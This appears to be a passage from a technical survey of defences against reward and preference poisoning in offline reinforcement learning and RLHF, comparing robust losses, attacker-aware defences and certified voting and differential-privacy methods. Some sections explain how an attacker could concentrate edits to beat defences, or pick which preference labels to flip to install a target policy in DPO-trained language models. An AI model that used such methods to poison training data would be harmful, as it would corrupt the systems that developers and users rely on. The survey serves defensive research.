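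Applying the method to IQL's value function raised the average score from 34.5 to 44.4 under random corruption and from 22.5 to 36.0 under adversarial corruption. The gains for RIQL were smaller, and its score fell in four of twelve settings. The attacks corrupt either the states alone or a mixture of states, actions and rewards, so there is no reward-only result to compare with the others. UWMSG and TRACER rely on corrupted data showing up as high uncertainty, which Xu and Chen point out may not always happen.

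He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, studied learners that train offline and then continue online, with corrupted data in both stages. They found that corrupted data give the offline policy heavy tails, spreading small probabilities over many poor actions. The effect was stronger under reward attacks, and stronger for RIQL than for IQL. Their method, RPEX, makes the learner less likely to explore actions that the policy rarely picks and that have below-average estimated values. It improved performance by about 13.6% over all types of corruption.

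This matters little to a learner that never goes online, because it normally takes its most probable action, so the tails have no effect. RPEX also relies on value estimates from the corrupted record. If false rewards have made a good action look bad, RPEX would make the learner less likely to try it, and only trying it could correct the mistake.

### Honest entries that look suspicious

Discounting uncertain entries makes the estimate worse when those entries are the unedited ones. In the dosing example, suppose the attacker leaves the high-dose patient's reward unchanged and adds 0.05 to the reward of each of the 100 low-dose patients. The low-dose rewards now fit a $\theta$ of 1 instead of 0.5. Ordinary least squares gives 0.75, because the high-dose patient's reward still has half the influence. The weighted version gives 0.95, because it discounts that reward, which is the only evidence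 against the attacker's edits. This attack requires a total change of 5, ten times as much as editing the high-dose patient's reward, but no single change is larger than 0.05.

Weighting can also do harm when the dataset is clean. In the earlier example of an action with four entries, all four have the same weight, so their average doesn't change, but together they count for only about a quarter of one entry. This makes the penalty for the action about four times as large as it would be without weighting. If the action is good but rare, the learner becomes even less likely to choose it.

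### An attacker who knows the defence

The tests of RIQL and TRACER include optimised attacks on states, actions and next states. These attacks use an EDAC agent trained on clean data to search for the changes that most reduce its value estimates. The attack on rewards just multiplies randomly chosen rewards by a negative number, without optimisation.

These defences are well suited to randomly placed edits. If 30% of the rewards are false and spread evenly, most of the rewards around almost any state are still true, and the Huber loss can follow the majority. An attacker who knew this would concentrate the edits. For an action that makes up 2% of the data, changing just over 1% of the dataset is enough to make most of its rewards false. The Huber loss would then favour the false rewards and treat the true ones as outliers. If the attacker changed all of the action's rewards by the same amount,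 there would be no particular reason to expect the ensemble to disagree about them either.

On the walker2d medium-replay data, the policy contrast attack hurt IQL far more than random sign flips with the same total budget. Xu, Gumaste and Singh did not test it on UWMSG, RIQL or TRACER. RIQL might resist the attack better than IQL, since the edits are spread out and not designed to outnumber the unedited rewards around each action, but an attacker who knew about the Huber loss could adapt the attack to overcome this.

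## Can a learner reason about the attacker or certify its policy?

A defence that flags unusual entries can fail once the attacker knows what it checks for. Two other approaches start from assumptions about the attack. One uses the attacker's goal to infer what the original rewards might have been, then chooses a policy that does well even in the worst case. This can halve the damage from the kind of attacker it assumes, but other attackers can defeat it with little effort. The other approach trains the policy so that a limited number of edits provably can't change its actions, or can't lower its return below a known level. This guarantee holds against any attacker, but only for edits to a small part of the data.

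### Working back to the original rewards

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume an attacker who wants to install a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ with the smallest possible edits. The attacker replaces the true reward function $\bar R$ with the $\hat R$ that solves

$$\min_{\hat R}\ \lVert \hat R-\bar R\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\rho^{\,\pi^\dagger}\ \ge\ \hat\rho^{\,\pi}+m\quad\text{for every other deterministic policy }\pi$$

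Here $\hat\rho^{\,\pi}$ is the policy's expected discounted return under the edited rewards, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, and $m$ is the attack margin. The attacker has no budget limit.

Such an attacker stops as soon as the target leads every rival by $m$. Any rival the target had to overtake therefore ends up exactly $m$ behind, which gives the learner a clue.

Suppose treatments A, B and C are worth 10, 4 and 3, and the attacker wants the learner to choose B with a margin of 1. The smallest edit lowers A by 3.5 and raises B by 3.5, so the learner sees 6.5, 7.5 and 3. If there was an attack, B must be the target because it looks best. A is exactly 1 behind B, so the original values could have been $6.5+x$ for A and $7.5-x$ for B, for any $x \ge 0$. C is more than 1 behind B, so this attacker would not have needed to change it.

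A learner that picks B could lose any amount, because $x$ could be large. If it picks A at least as often as B, a larger $x$ can't hurt it. The best such policy is a coin flip between A and B, which is worth 7 whatever $x$ is. An undefended learner would get 4 and a fully informed one 10, so the defence halves the loss. In a similar example by Banihashem and colleagues, two of seven actions tie for second place behind the target, and the defence picks the target and those two actions a third of the time each.

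With many states, the learner solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{R}\ \rho_R^{\,\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat R=\mathcal A(R,\pi^\dagger,m)$$

where $\mathcal A$ stands for the attacker's calculation. There are infinitely many possible original rewards, but they all differ from $\hat R$ in known directions. This turns the problem into a linear program: the learner maximises its return on the edited rewards, subject to

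$$\big\langle \psi^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}}-\psi^{\pi^\dagger},\ \psi^{\pi}\big\rangle\ \ge\ 0$$

for every suspicious pair $(s,a)$. The vector $\psi^\pi$ lists how often policy $\pi$ takes each action in each state, and $\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}$ is the target policy with its action in state $s$ changed to $a$. A pair is suspicious if this changed policy is exactly $m$ behind the target. In the treatment example, the constraint is just that the learner picks A at least as often as B.

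Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does at least as well on the true rewards as on the edited ones. The learner can calculate the policy's return on the edited rewards, so it has a lower bound on the policy's true return, a guarantee that the target policy lacks.

The paper also compares the defence with adopting the target policy. If actions don't affect which state comes next, the defence loses at most half as much as the target policy, plus $m$ times the number of states. In some tasks, no defence can reduce the loss to much less than half the target policy's. But if actions strongly affect the next state, the defence can do worse than the target policy on some of the possible original rewards.

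The defence was tested on a navigation task with nine states and a grid world with 18. Without it, the learner scored −0.26 and −1.75, compared with 0.45 and −0.70 for the best policies. The defence improved the score significantly in both tasks, as long as the learner did not underestimate the margin.

### When the attacker is not the assumed one

The learner normally doesn't know the margin, so it sets an upper limit on it. If the policy that looks best beats the second-best by no more than that limit, the learner acts as if there had been an attack. Otherwise it uses the rewards as given.

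With a limit of 2, the learner in the treatment example flips a coin between A and B. If the recorded values of 6.5 and 7.5 were genuine, it loses half a point on average. With a limit of 0.5, it picks B, which is the right choice if the data are clean but loses 6 points if they are not. The learner can't work out which limit to use from the rewards alone, much as Zhang and colleagues' impossibility result would suggest.

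An attacker who knows the learner's limit can choose a margin above it. If the limit is 2, a margin just above 2 defeats the defence completely and needs edits only 14% larger than a margin of 1 does. Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, treat the choice of setting as a repeated game. Over $T$ rounds, their defender falls an amount of order $\sqrt T$ behind one that always uses the best setting. This approach relies on learning from earlier rounds, which someone who trains once on a fixed dataset doesn't have.

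The floor also depends on how the attacker measures the size of the edits. An attacker who minimises the total change might leave A at 10 and raise B from 4 to 11, for the same total change of 7 as before. The learner again flips a coin and gets 7 on average, but the edited rewards imply a floor of 10.5. According to the 2023 journal version of the paper, the attacker's cost function affects both the learner's performance and how hard the defence is to compute.

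An attacker could exploit the defence to leave the learner worse off than with no defence. Suppose the edited values are 6 for A, 7.5 for B and 6.5 for C. C is now the closest rival to B, so the learner flips a coin between them and gets 3.5 on average, compared with 4 if undefended. This needs edits about 29% larger than the smallest successful attack. Banihashem and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence to future work.

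Noise is another problem, because the learner has to recognise exact ties. In the paper's tests, noise added after the attack did more harm than noise already in the rewards before it. Accepting approximate ties helped, but it can lower performance when there is no noise. The method also requires a finite number of states and known transition probabilities. A learner whose data have gaps would still need an ordinary uncertainty penalty, which the paper doesn't combine with this method.

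### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, make no assumption about the attacker's goal. The attacker may replace whole trajectories, which are complete recorded runs, with anything. The only limit is on how many. The method works as follows:

1. Sort the trajectories into $u$ groups with a hash, a fixed formula that assigns each trajectory using only its own contents. For Atari games, the formula adds up all the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by $u$. Editing one trajectory can't move any of the others.
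2. Train a separate policy on each group with an ordinary offline algorithm.
3. In each state, take the action that the most policies choose.
4. Calculate how many policies the attacker would have to corrupt to change the result.

Adding or removing one trajectory affects one policy. If the leading action has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the result survives up to

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

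additions or removals, if ties go to the leading action. With 50 policies and a vote of 35 to 15, that is ten. Replacing a trajectory counts as one removal and one addition, so the certificate covers five replacements.

The paper gives no separate certificate for reward edits, but its choice of hash implies a stronger one. The hash uses the states and ignores the rewards, so a trajectory with false rewards stays in its group and corrupts only one policy. Reward edits in ten trajectories would therefore not change the outcome of the same 35 to 15 vote.

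A variant adds up the votes over several recent steps. In one example, six policies split three to three in the current state, so corrupting one is enough to change the action. Over the last seven states, the count is 36 to 6, a gap of 30. Each corrupted policy can narrow that gap by at most 14, so the attacker has to corrupt three to change the action.

COPA can also compute a lower bound on the total return. For a given number of poisoned trajectories, it lists every action the vote could produce in each state, follows all the resulting paths and takes the lowest return. This requires an environment without randomness, and the number of paths grows exponentially. Wu, Li and colleagues therefore stop after 400 steps in the game Freeway, when a policy trained on clean data has scored only 4 points, and after 75 steps in Breakout, when it has scored only 2.

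The table shows their results for the simple vote with 50 groups, using DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm with no pessimism. Highway is a driving simulation.

| Environment | Additions or removals survived, average over states | Return with ordinary training | Return with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.8 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Breakout | 2.1 | 97.6 | 60.3 |
| Highway | 7.2 | 28.9 | 29.1 |

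In Freeway, going forward is usually the right move, so the policies mostly agree. Breakout needs frequent changes of direction, and the vote there gives weak certificates and probably lowers performance a lot, although the ordinary policy's returns varied widely. Adding up the votes over four steps lowered the return further, to 15.0 in Breakout and 13.4 in Highway.

The number of groups also limits how many changes the vote can survive. Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies survives at most 25 changes, however large the dataset is. That is about 0.02% of the 121,892 trajectories in the Freeway dataset and 0.01% of the 209,049 in the Breakout dataset. More groups would raise the limit, but each policy would then have less data to learn from.

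Like an uncertainty penalty, voting works against rare evidence, whether genuine or false. If only ten trajectories show that an unusual action is good, at most ten of the 50 policies can learn this, and the others will probably outvote them.

### Limiting the influence of each record

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) uses differential privacy instead. The original purpose of differential privacy is to let people train on sensitive records without revealing whether any one record was included. If a few records can't noticeably change the trained policy, neither can an attacker who edits only those records.

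At each training step, the method caps the size of the update and adds random noise. The result of training is then random. For any set of possible policies, the probability of getting one of them from the edited data is at most $e^{\eta}$ times the probability from the clean data, plus a small $\delta$, and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. If returns lie between 0 and $b$, it follows that

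$$J(\tilde\pi)\ \ge\ e^{-\eta}\,\big(J(\pi)-b\,\delta\big)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return after training on clean data and $J(\tilde\pi)$ is the return after training on edited data. $\eta$ grows with the number of edits and shrinks as the noise increases. With a clean return of 80 out of 100, $\eta=0.5$ and $\delta=0.01$, the floor is about 48. Liu and colleagues get better floors from a related definition called Rényi differential privacy.

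Unlike COPA's return bound, this one allows randomness in the environment and continuous actions. Edits can be counted as trajectories or as single entries, and each way of counting has its own training procedure. For single actions, Liu and colleagues train 50 noisy policies and certify the most common choice. The table compares this method with COPA, using DQN. Its returns cannot be compared with those in the previous table because the set-ups differ.

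| Training | Freeway return | Freeway trajectories certified | Breakout return | Breakout trajectories certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 20.1 | – | 385.4 | – |
| Low noise | 16.9 | 32.6 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| High noise | 16.0 | 102.4 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 325.7 | 6.6 |

On Freeway, medium noise gives almost six times COPA's average certificate at about the same return, but on Breakout the difference at a similar return is small.

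The paper's headline comparison makes the improvement look much larger. The paper certifies that the return in Freeway falls by less than half when an attacker poisons up to 7.17% of the trajectories, compared with 0.008% for COPA. But the new Freeway dataset has only 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is 70 of them, while 0.008% would be less than one. COPA's percentage therefore seems to refer to the original dataset of 121,892 trajectories, where it is about ten. Counted in trajectories, the improvement is about sevenfold, not 900-fold. For Breakout, the percentages are 2.05% and 0.0075%, which the same calculation puts at about 75 trajectories and 16 for COPA.

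### Certified sizes and real attack budgets

Liu and colleagues certify all kinds of edits together and give no separate figure for rewards, but they tested two reward-only attacks. They trained IQL with medium noise on 2,000 HalfCheetah trajectories. IQL scored 87.0 on clean data with this noise, compared with 96.5 without it.

| Trajectories attacked | Return with random rewards | Return with negated rewards | Certified floor |
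|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.7 | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| 20% | 75.9 | 61.0 | 23.2 |

Neither attack is optimised, so the worst-case return with 20% of the trajectories poisoned could lie between 23.2 and 61.0. The guaranteed minimum at 10% is still useful, because a company that buys a tenth of its trajectories from a dishonest supplier would keep at least 56% of the clean return, whatever those trajectories contained.

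The certificates provide little information about the attacks that most other studies use. Those studies often edit 10% to 30% of entries, scattered across the dataset. In HalfCheetah, where each trajectory has 1,000 steps, a random 10% would include about 100 entries from every trajectory, so the trajectory certificate would not apply. The certificates for single entries are far smaller, averaging 160 entries out of two million, or 0.008%, on Freeway with high noise. An attacker who changed one reward in each of the 976 trajectories would exceed the average certificate of either kind.

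Neither method accounts for the size of an edit, so changing one reward by 0.001 counts as much against the certificate as replacing it completely. The certificates are therefore hard to compare with the budget of Xu, Gumaste and Singh's attack, which limits the total change but lets the attacker spread it over most of the dataset.

### Stable is not the same as good

The enlarged penalty of Zhang and colleagues keeps the learner close to the best policy that the data cover, as long as someone supplies the share of edited data. A certificate compares the learner only with the policy it would have learned from clean data, and that policy may be poor. Even a policy that ignored the data would have a perfect certificate. But a certificate doesn't require anyone to guess the share of edited data before training. It gives the number of edits each decision can withstand, and the user judges whether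 that is enough.

The return floors are hard to use after an attack. To calculate $J(\pi)$, Liu and colleagues play 500 test games with policies trained on the clean dataset. A victim who has only the poisoned dataset can't do this. And if the victim could run test games with the true rewards, it would be simpler to measure the poisoned policy directly.

The action certificates don't have this problem, because the number of changes between two datasets is the same in both directions. If the result of a COPA vote on poisoned data would stay the same after any ten changes to the data, and the attacker made no more than ten, training on the clean data would have led to the same action. A hospital could calculate how many changes each patient's vote can withstand, without a simulator, and refer cases with close votes to a doctor.

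Theoretical work from 2026 offers other kinds of guarantee. Tran and colleagues bound how far a learned policy can be from the best one, but they don't compute a certificate for a trained policy. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a convex program that applies to online learners. It can check a set of similar target policies at once if they all visit the same states. Otherwise, a defender would have to run it separately for every harmful policy they could think of.

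## Does pessimism help when rewards come from human preferences?

Many datasets contain human preferences instead of rewards. People find it hard to score a chatbot's answer, but they can usually tell which of two answers they prefer, so developers collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model that scores every answer. An attacker who reverses some comparisons therefore also changes the scores of answers outside those comparisons. Pessimism can provably limit this damage, but the learner again has to know how many comparisons might be false, and the proven limits are loose.

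### Rewards inferred from choices

The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $a_1$ to answer $a_2$ for a prompt $s$:

$$P(a_1\succ a_2\mid s)=\frac{e^{r(s,a_1)}}{e^{r(s,a_1)}+e^{r(s,a_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(s,a_1)-r(s,a_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Only the difference in reward matters. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, 1 gives 73% and 2 gives 88%.

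In offline learning from human feedback, the learner has a fixed set of such comparisons. The standard method fits the reward model that makes the recorded choices most likely, then trains a policy to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons without first fitting a reward model.

For example, suppose a reward model adds a bonus $w$ to any answer that cites a source. The data contain 100 comparisons between an answer with a source and one without, and people preferred the answer with a source in 70 of them. The best fit is $w=\ln(70/30)=0.85$. If the attacker reverses 40 of those 70 choices, $w$ becomes −0.85, and the model lowers the reward for sourced answers to every prompt, including prompts outside the edited comparisons. If the learner kept a separate average for each action, the attack would affect only the actions whose rewards were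 edited.

### Two kinds of caution

A learner can be pessimistic by building a confidence set of all reward models that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best one. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across the set.

The other, much more common kind of caution is a penalty for leaving a reference policy, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. With a fitted reward $\hat r$, the learner solves

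$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\big[\hat r(s,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\hat r(s,a)/\beta}$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far apart two policies are. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, and poisoned comparisons make the worse one look better by 1. With $\beta=0.5$ the learner gives the worse answer 88% of the time, and with $\beta=2$ it does so 62% of the time. The larger $\beta$ helps, but it would have held back a genuine improvement by the same amount. It also takes no account of how many comparisons support the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) argues that this penalty makes learners needlessly pessimistic, and that too much pessimism leads them to reject good policies.

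A confidence set based only on the amount of data, like a count-based penalty, accounts for scarce comparisons but not for falsified ones. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore handles the two problems separately. It gives each comparison its own noise term, which can account for a choice to which the reward model assigns a low probability. This limits the influence of any single comparison, much as the Huber loss does. A separate pessimistic term lowers the rewards of answers that are rare under a baseline policy.

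### A guarantee for a known share of false comparisons

Mandal and colleagues combine pessimism with an allowance for corruption. Their attacker reads $N$ comparisons between recorded runs and changes up to $\varepsilon N$ of them, including the choices, the runs or both. When the data have gaps, the learner works as follows:

1. Fit the reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood. The learner fits the model, drops the $\varepsilon N$ comparisons that the model finds least likely, and repeats this until the fit stops improving.
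2. Build a confidence set of all reward models whose average log-likelihood is within about $6\varepsilon H\sqrt d$ of the fitted one, plus a term that shrinks with more data. $H$ is the number of steps and $d$ the number of features.
3. Find the reward model in the set under which the best policy gains least over a reference policy. Train on that reward model with a corruption-robust offline algorithm, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues.

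Trimming alone can help or harm. In the example with sources, suppose the attacker reverses 10 choices, leaving 60 for the source and 40 against. An ordinary fit gives $w=0.41$. Dropping the 10 worst-fitting comparisons leaves 60 for and 30 against, which raises $w$ to 0.69, closer to the original 0.85. But if the attacker reverses 25 choices, leaving 45 for and 55 against, the choices for the source become the minority and fit worst. Dropping 25 of them leaves 20 for and 55 against, and $w$ falls from −0.20 to −1.01. The confidence set is meant to allow for such mistakes by keeping the true reward model among the candidates.

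How fast the remaining error grows with $\varepsilon$ depends on coverage. The table leaves out all the other factors, which can be large.

| Coverage condition | Growth of the error | 1% corrupted | 0.01% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage: the data vary in every direction of the features | $\varepsilon\,e^{\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}}$ | 0.086 | 0.0021 |
| Bounded generalised coverage ratio: the recorded runs represent the target policy's average features well | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 0.10 | 0.010 |
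| Low relative condition number: the data vary enough in the directions that matter for the target policy | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 | 0.10 |

With uniform coverage, the learner uses the trimmed reward model directly and needs no confidence set, so pessimism matters only in the other two cases, as it did for directly edited rewards. Mandal and colleagues attribute the slow $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ rate to their search through the confidence set, which uses only the values that the offline algorithm returns and must estimate from them which direction to move. A second algorithm also returns the direction and achieves $\sqrt\varepsilon$, but under a different coverage condition. For directly edited rewards, the unavoidable loss grows only in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so there may be room for a better method.

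The confidence set can also become too wide to be useful. With 10 steps, 100 features and 1% of the comparisons corrupted, the allowance is $6\times0.01\times10\times10=6$. A reward model that rates everything equally predicts each choice with probability 1/2, so its average log-likelihood is at most 0.69 below that of the fitted model. This is within the allowance, so the set includes it, as it would whenever more than about 0.12% of the comparisons were corrupted. Under that reward model no policy beats the reference policy, so the learner can't guarantee any improvement. The constant 6 comes from a proof, and a practical version might use a much smaller one. But the theory covers only linear environments, and Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world, leaving language models to future work.

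### Choosing which labels to flip

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who wants to install a chosen policy by reversing as few comparisons as possible. The attack targets DPO with a log-linear policy, in which the probability of answer $a$ to prompt $s$ is proportional to $e^{\psi(s,a)^\top\theta}$ for known features $\psi$ and learned weights $\theta$. DPO keeps the learned policy near the reference policy, and an extra term $\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2$ pulls the weights towards the reference weights, but this learner is not pessimistic because it has no confidence set or uncertainty penalty.

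The attack works because reversing a comparison changes the training gradient by a fixed vector $v_i$, which the attacker can calculate before training starts. Each comparison pushes the weights towards the preferred answer, and the push is weaker if the policy already agrees with the choice. Reversing the choice removes that push and adds one in the opposite direction. The total change is fixed because the sizes of the two pushes always add up to the same number, as $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$.

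To make the target policy the end point of training, the attacker has to cancel the gradient $g^\dagger$ that the clean data would produce there:

$$\min_{x\in\{0,1\}^n}\ \sum_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i x_i v_i=-g^\dagger$$

where $x_i=1$ means that the attacker reverses comparison $i$. Finding the best selection is computationally hard in general. Yang and colleagues use a slower method based on lattices to look for the fewest flips, and a fast greedy method for an attacker with a fixed budget.

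Yang and colleagues tested both methods on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using features from a small pretrained language model. The slower method worked with 7 flips among 50 comparisons, or 14%, and the greedy method with 10 among 401, or 2.5%. But they chose the number of flips themselves. They picked comparisons at random, worked out the policy that reversing them would produce, made it the target, and checked whether the attack could find the same comparisons. This guaranteed that an attack existed. They didn't choose the target to be harmful, so the results don't show how many flips a harmful target would need.

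In one test with 50 comparisons, both methods found all seven planted flips in under a second. Retraining on the edited data moved the policy 0.224 away from the clean one, while elsewhere the attacked policies were about 0.012 from their targets. The 0.012 figure is weak evidence of the attack's success, because it hardly changed when the attack missed many of the planted flips. The greedy method also made more mistakes on a random sample of comparisons than on a sample chosen to contain few similar comparisons, and a real attacker can't choose the victim's data.

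Yang and colleagues also prove that the attacker needs at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ flips when feature vectors have length at most 1. Because of the pull towards the reference weights, the size of the gradient at a target is at least $\lambda$ times the target's distance from the clean solution. With $\lambda=10$ and $\beta=1$, a target at distance 2 requires at least 10 flips, and doubling $\lambda$ raises this to 20. The stronger pull also keeps the clean solution closer to the reference weights, so the learner learns less from honest comparisons too.

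A linear reward model has the same property, since flipping a preference label changes its gradient by a fixed vector. An attacker could use this to shift the centre of a pessimistic learner's confidence set. Whether the final policy would also shift depends on the width of the set and on how the learner trains the policy. Yang and colleagues don't test a pessimistic learner.

Their later defence is not pessimistic either. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) drop the $K$ comparisons whose reversal would change the gradient most. Someone has to supply $K$, which is an upper limit on the number of flips. The method doesn't try to identify the false comparisons, so it can drop honest ones. Their explicit bound on the resulting harm is at least as large as the most that $K$ flips could shift an undefended learner's gradient.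 The guarantee therefore improves on having no defence only if the learner would have learned nearly the same thing from the remaining comparisons alone. In their experiments, the method helped most when the flips were concentrated on the comparisons it drops.

### Honest reward models also mislead

Pessimism has worked better against over-optimisation, in which a policy exploits the mistakes of an unpoisoned but imperfect reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) study this in *From Curiosity to Caution* for best-of-N selection, where a language model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks one. As $N$ grows, the candidates include more unusual answers that the reward model overrates, and accuracy eventually falls.

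Their remedy is a lower confidence bound. They train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtract a multiple of the second network's prediction error from each answer's score. The error is larger for unfamiliar answers. In one case, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 512 candidates. GSM8K and MATH-500 contain math problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on GSM8K.

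| Task | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

The penalty clearly helps. On the last two tasks, the reward model was so unreliable that ignoring its score worked best.

The experiments by Yu and colleagues contain no poisoned comparisons. The penalty depends on how familiar an answer is, and a familiar answer can still have the wrong score. Suppose an attacker's comparisons teach the reward model to prefer answers without a safety warning, and a third of the candidates have no warning. Such answers are typical, so the second network should predict their features well and the penalty should be small. The method might work better against an attacker who promotes an unusual kind of answer.

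### When the worst case leaves no choice

Pessimism can fail even when no labels have been poisoned. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a learner that must pick a good answer from several candidates, using past examples whose answers are marked good or bad. The paper's pessimistic learner considers every reward function that fits the examples and rates at least one candidate as good. It accepts an answer only if all of those functions rate it as good.

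This works when the answers have a known order and every answer up to some unknown point is good. If the candidates are numbers 3 and 7, number 3 must be good, because at least one of them is.

In the counterexample, each prompt has two possible answers, A and B. A is guaranteed to be good for every prompt except one, for which B is guaranteed to be good instead. The other answer to each prompt may be good or bad. The learner doesn't know which prompt is the exception, so when it must choose between A and B for a new prompt, it can't rule out that this is the one. Some of the remaining reward functions rate only A as good and others rate only B as good, so the pessimistic score is 0 for both answers and the learner has no basis for choosing.

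The problem is easy to solve. A learner can pick A unless the examples show that A is bad for that prompt. It will rarely be wrong, because A is bad for only one prompt, and if that prompt were common, it would have appeared in the examples. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner can also solve the problem by comparing candidates in pairs and picking the one with the most wins.

Allowing for false comparisons makes this kind of tie more likely, because the learner must consider more reward models. In the example with 1% corruption, the confidence set of Mandal and colleagues already includes a reward model that rates everything equally.
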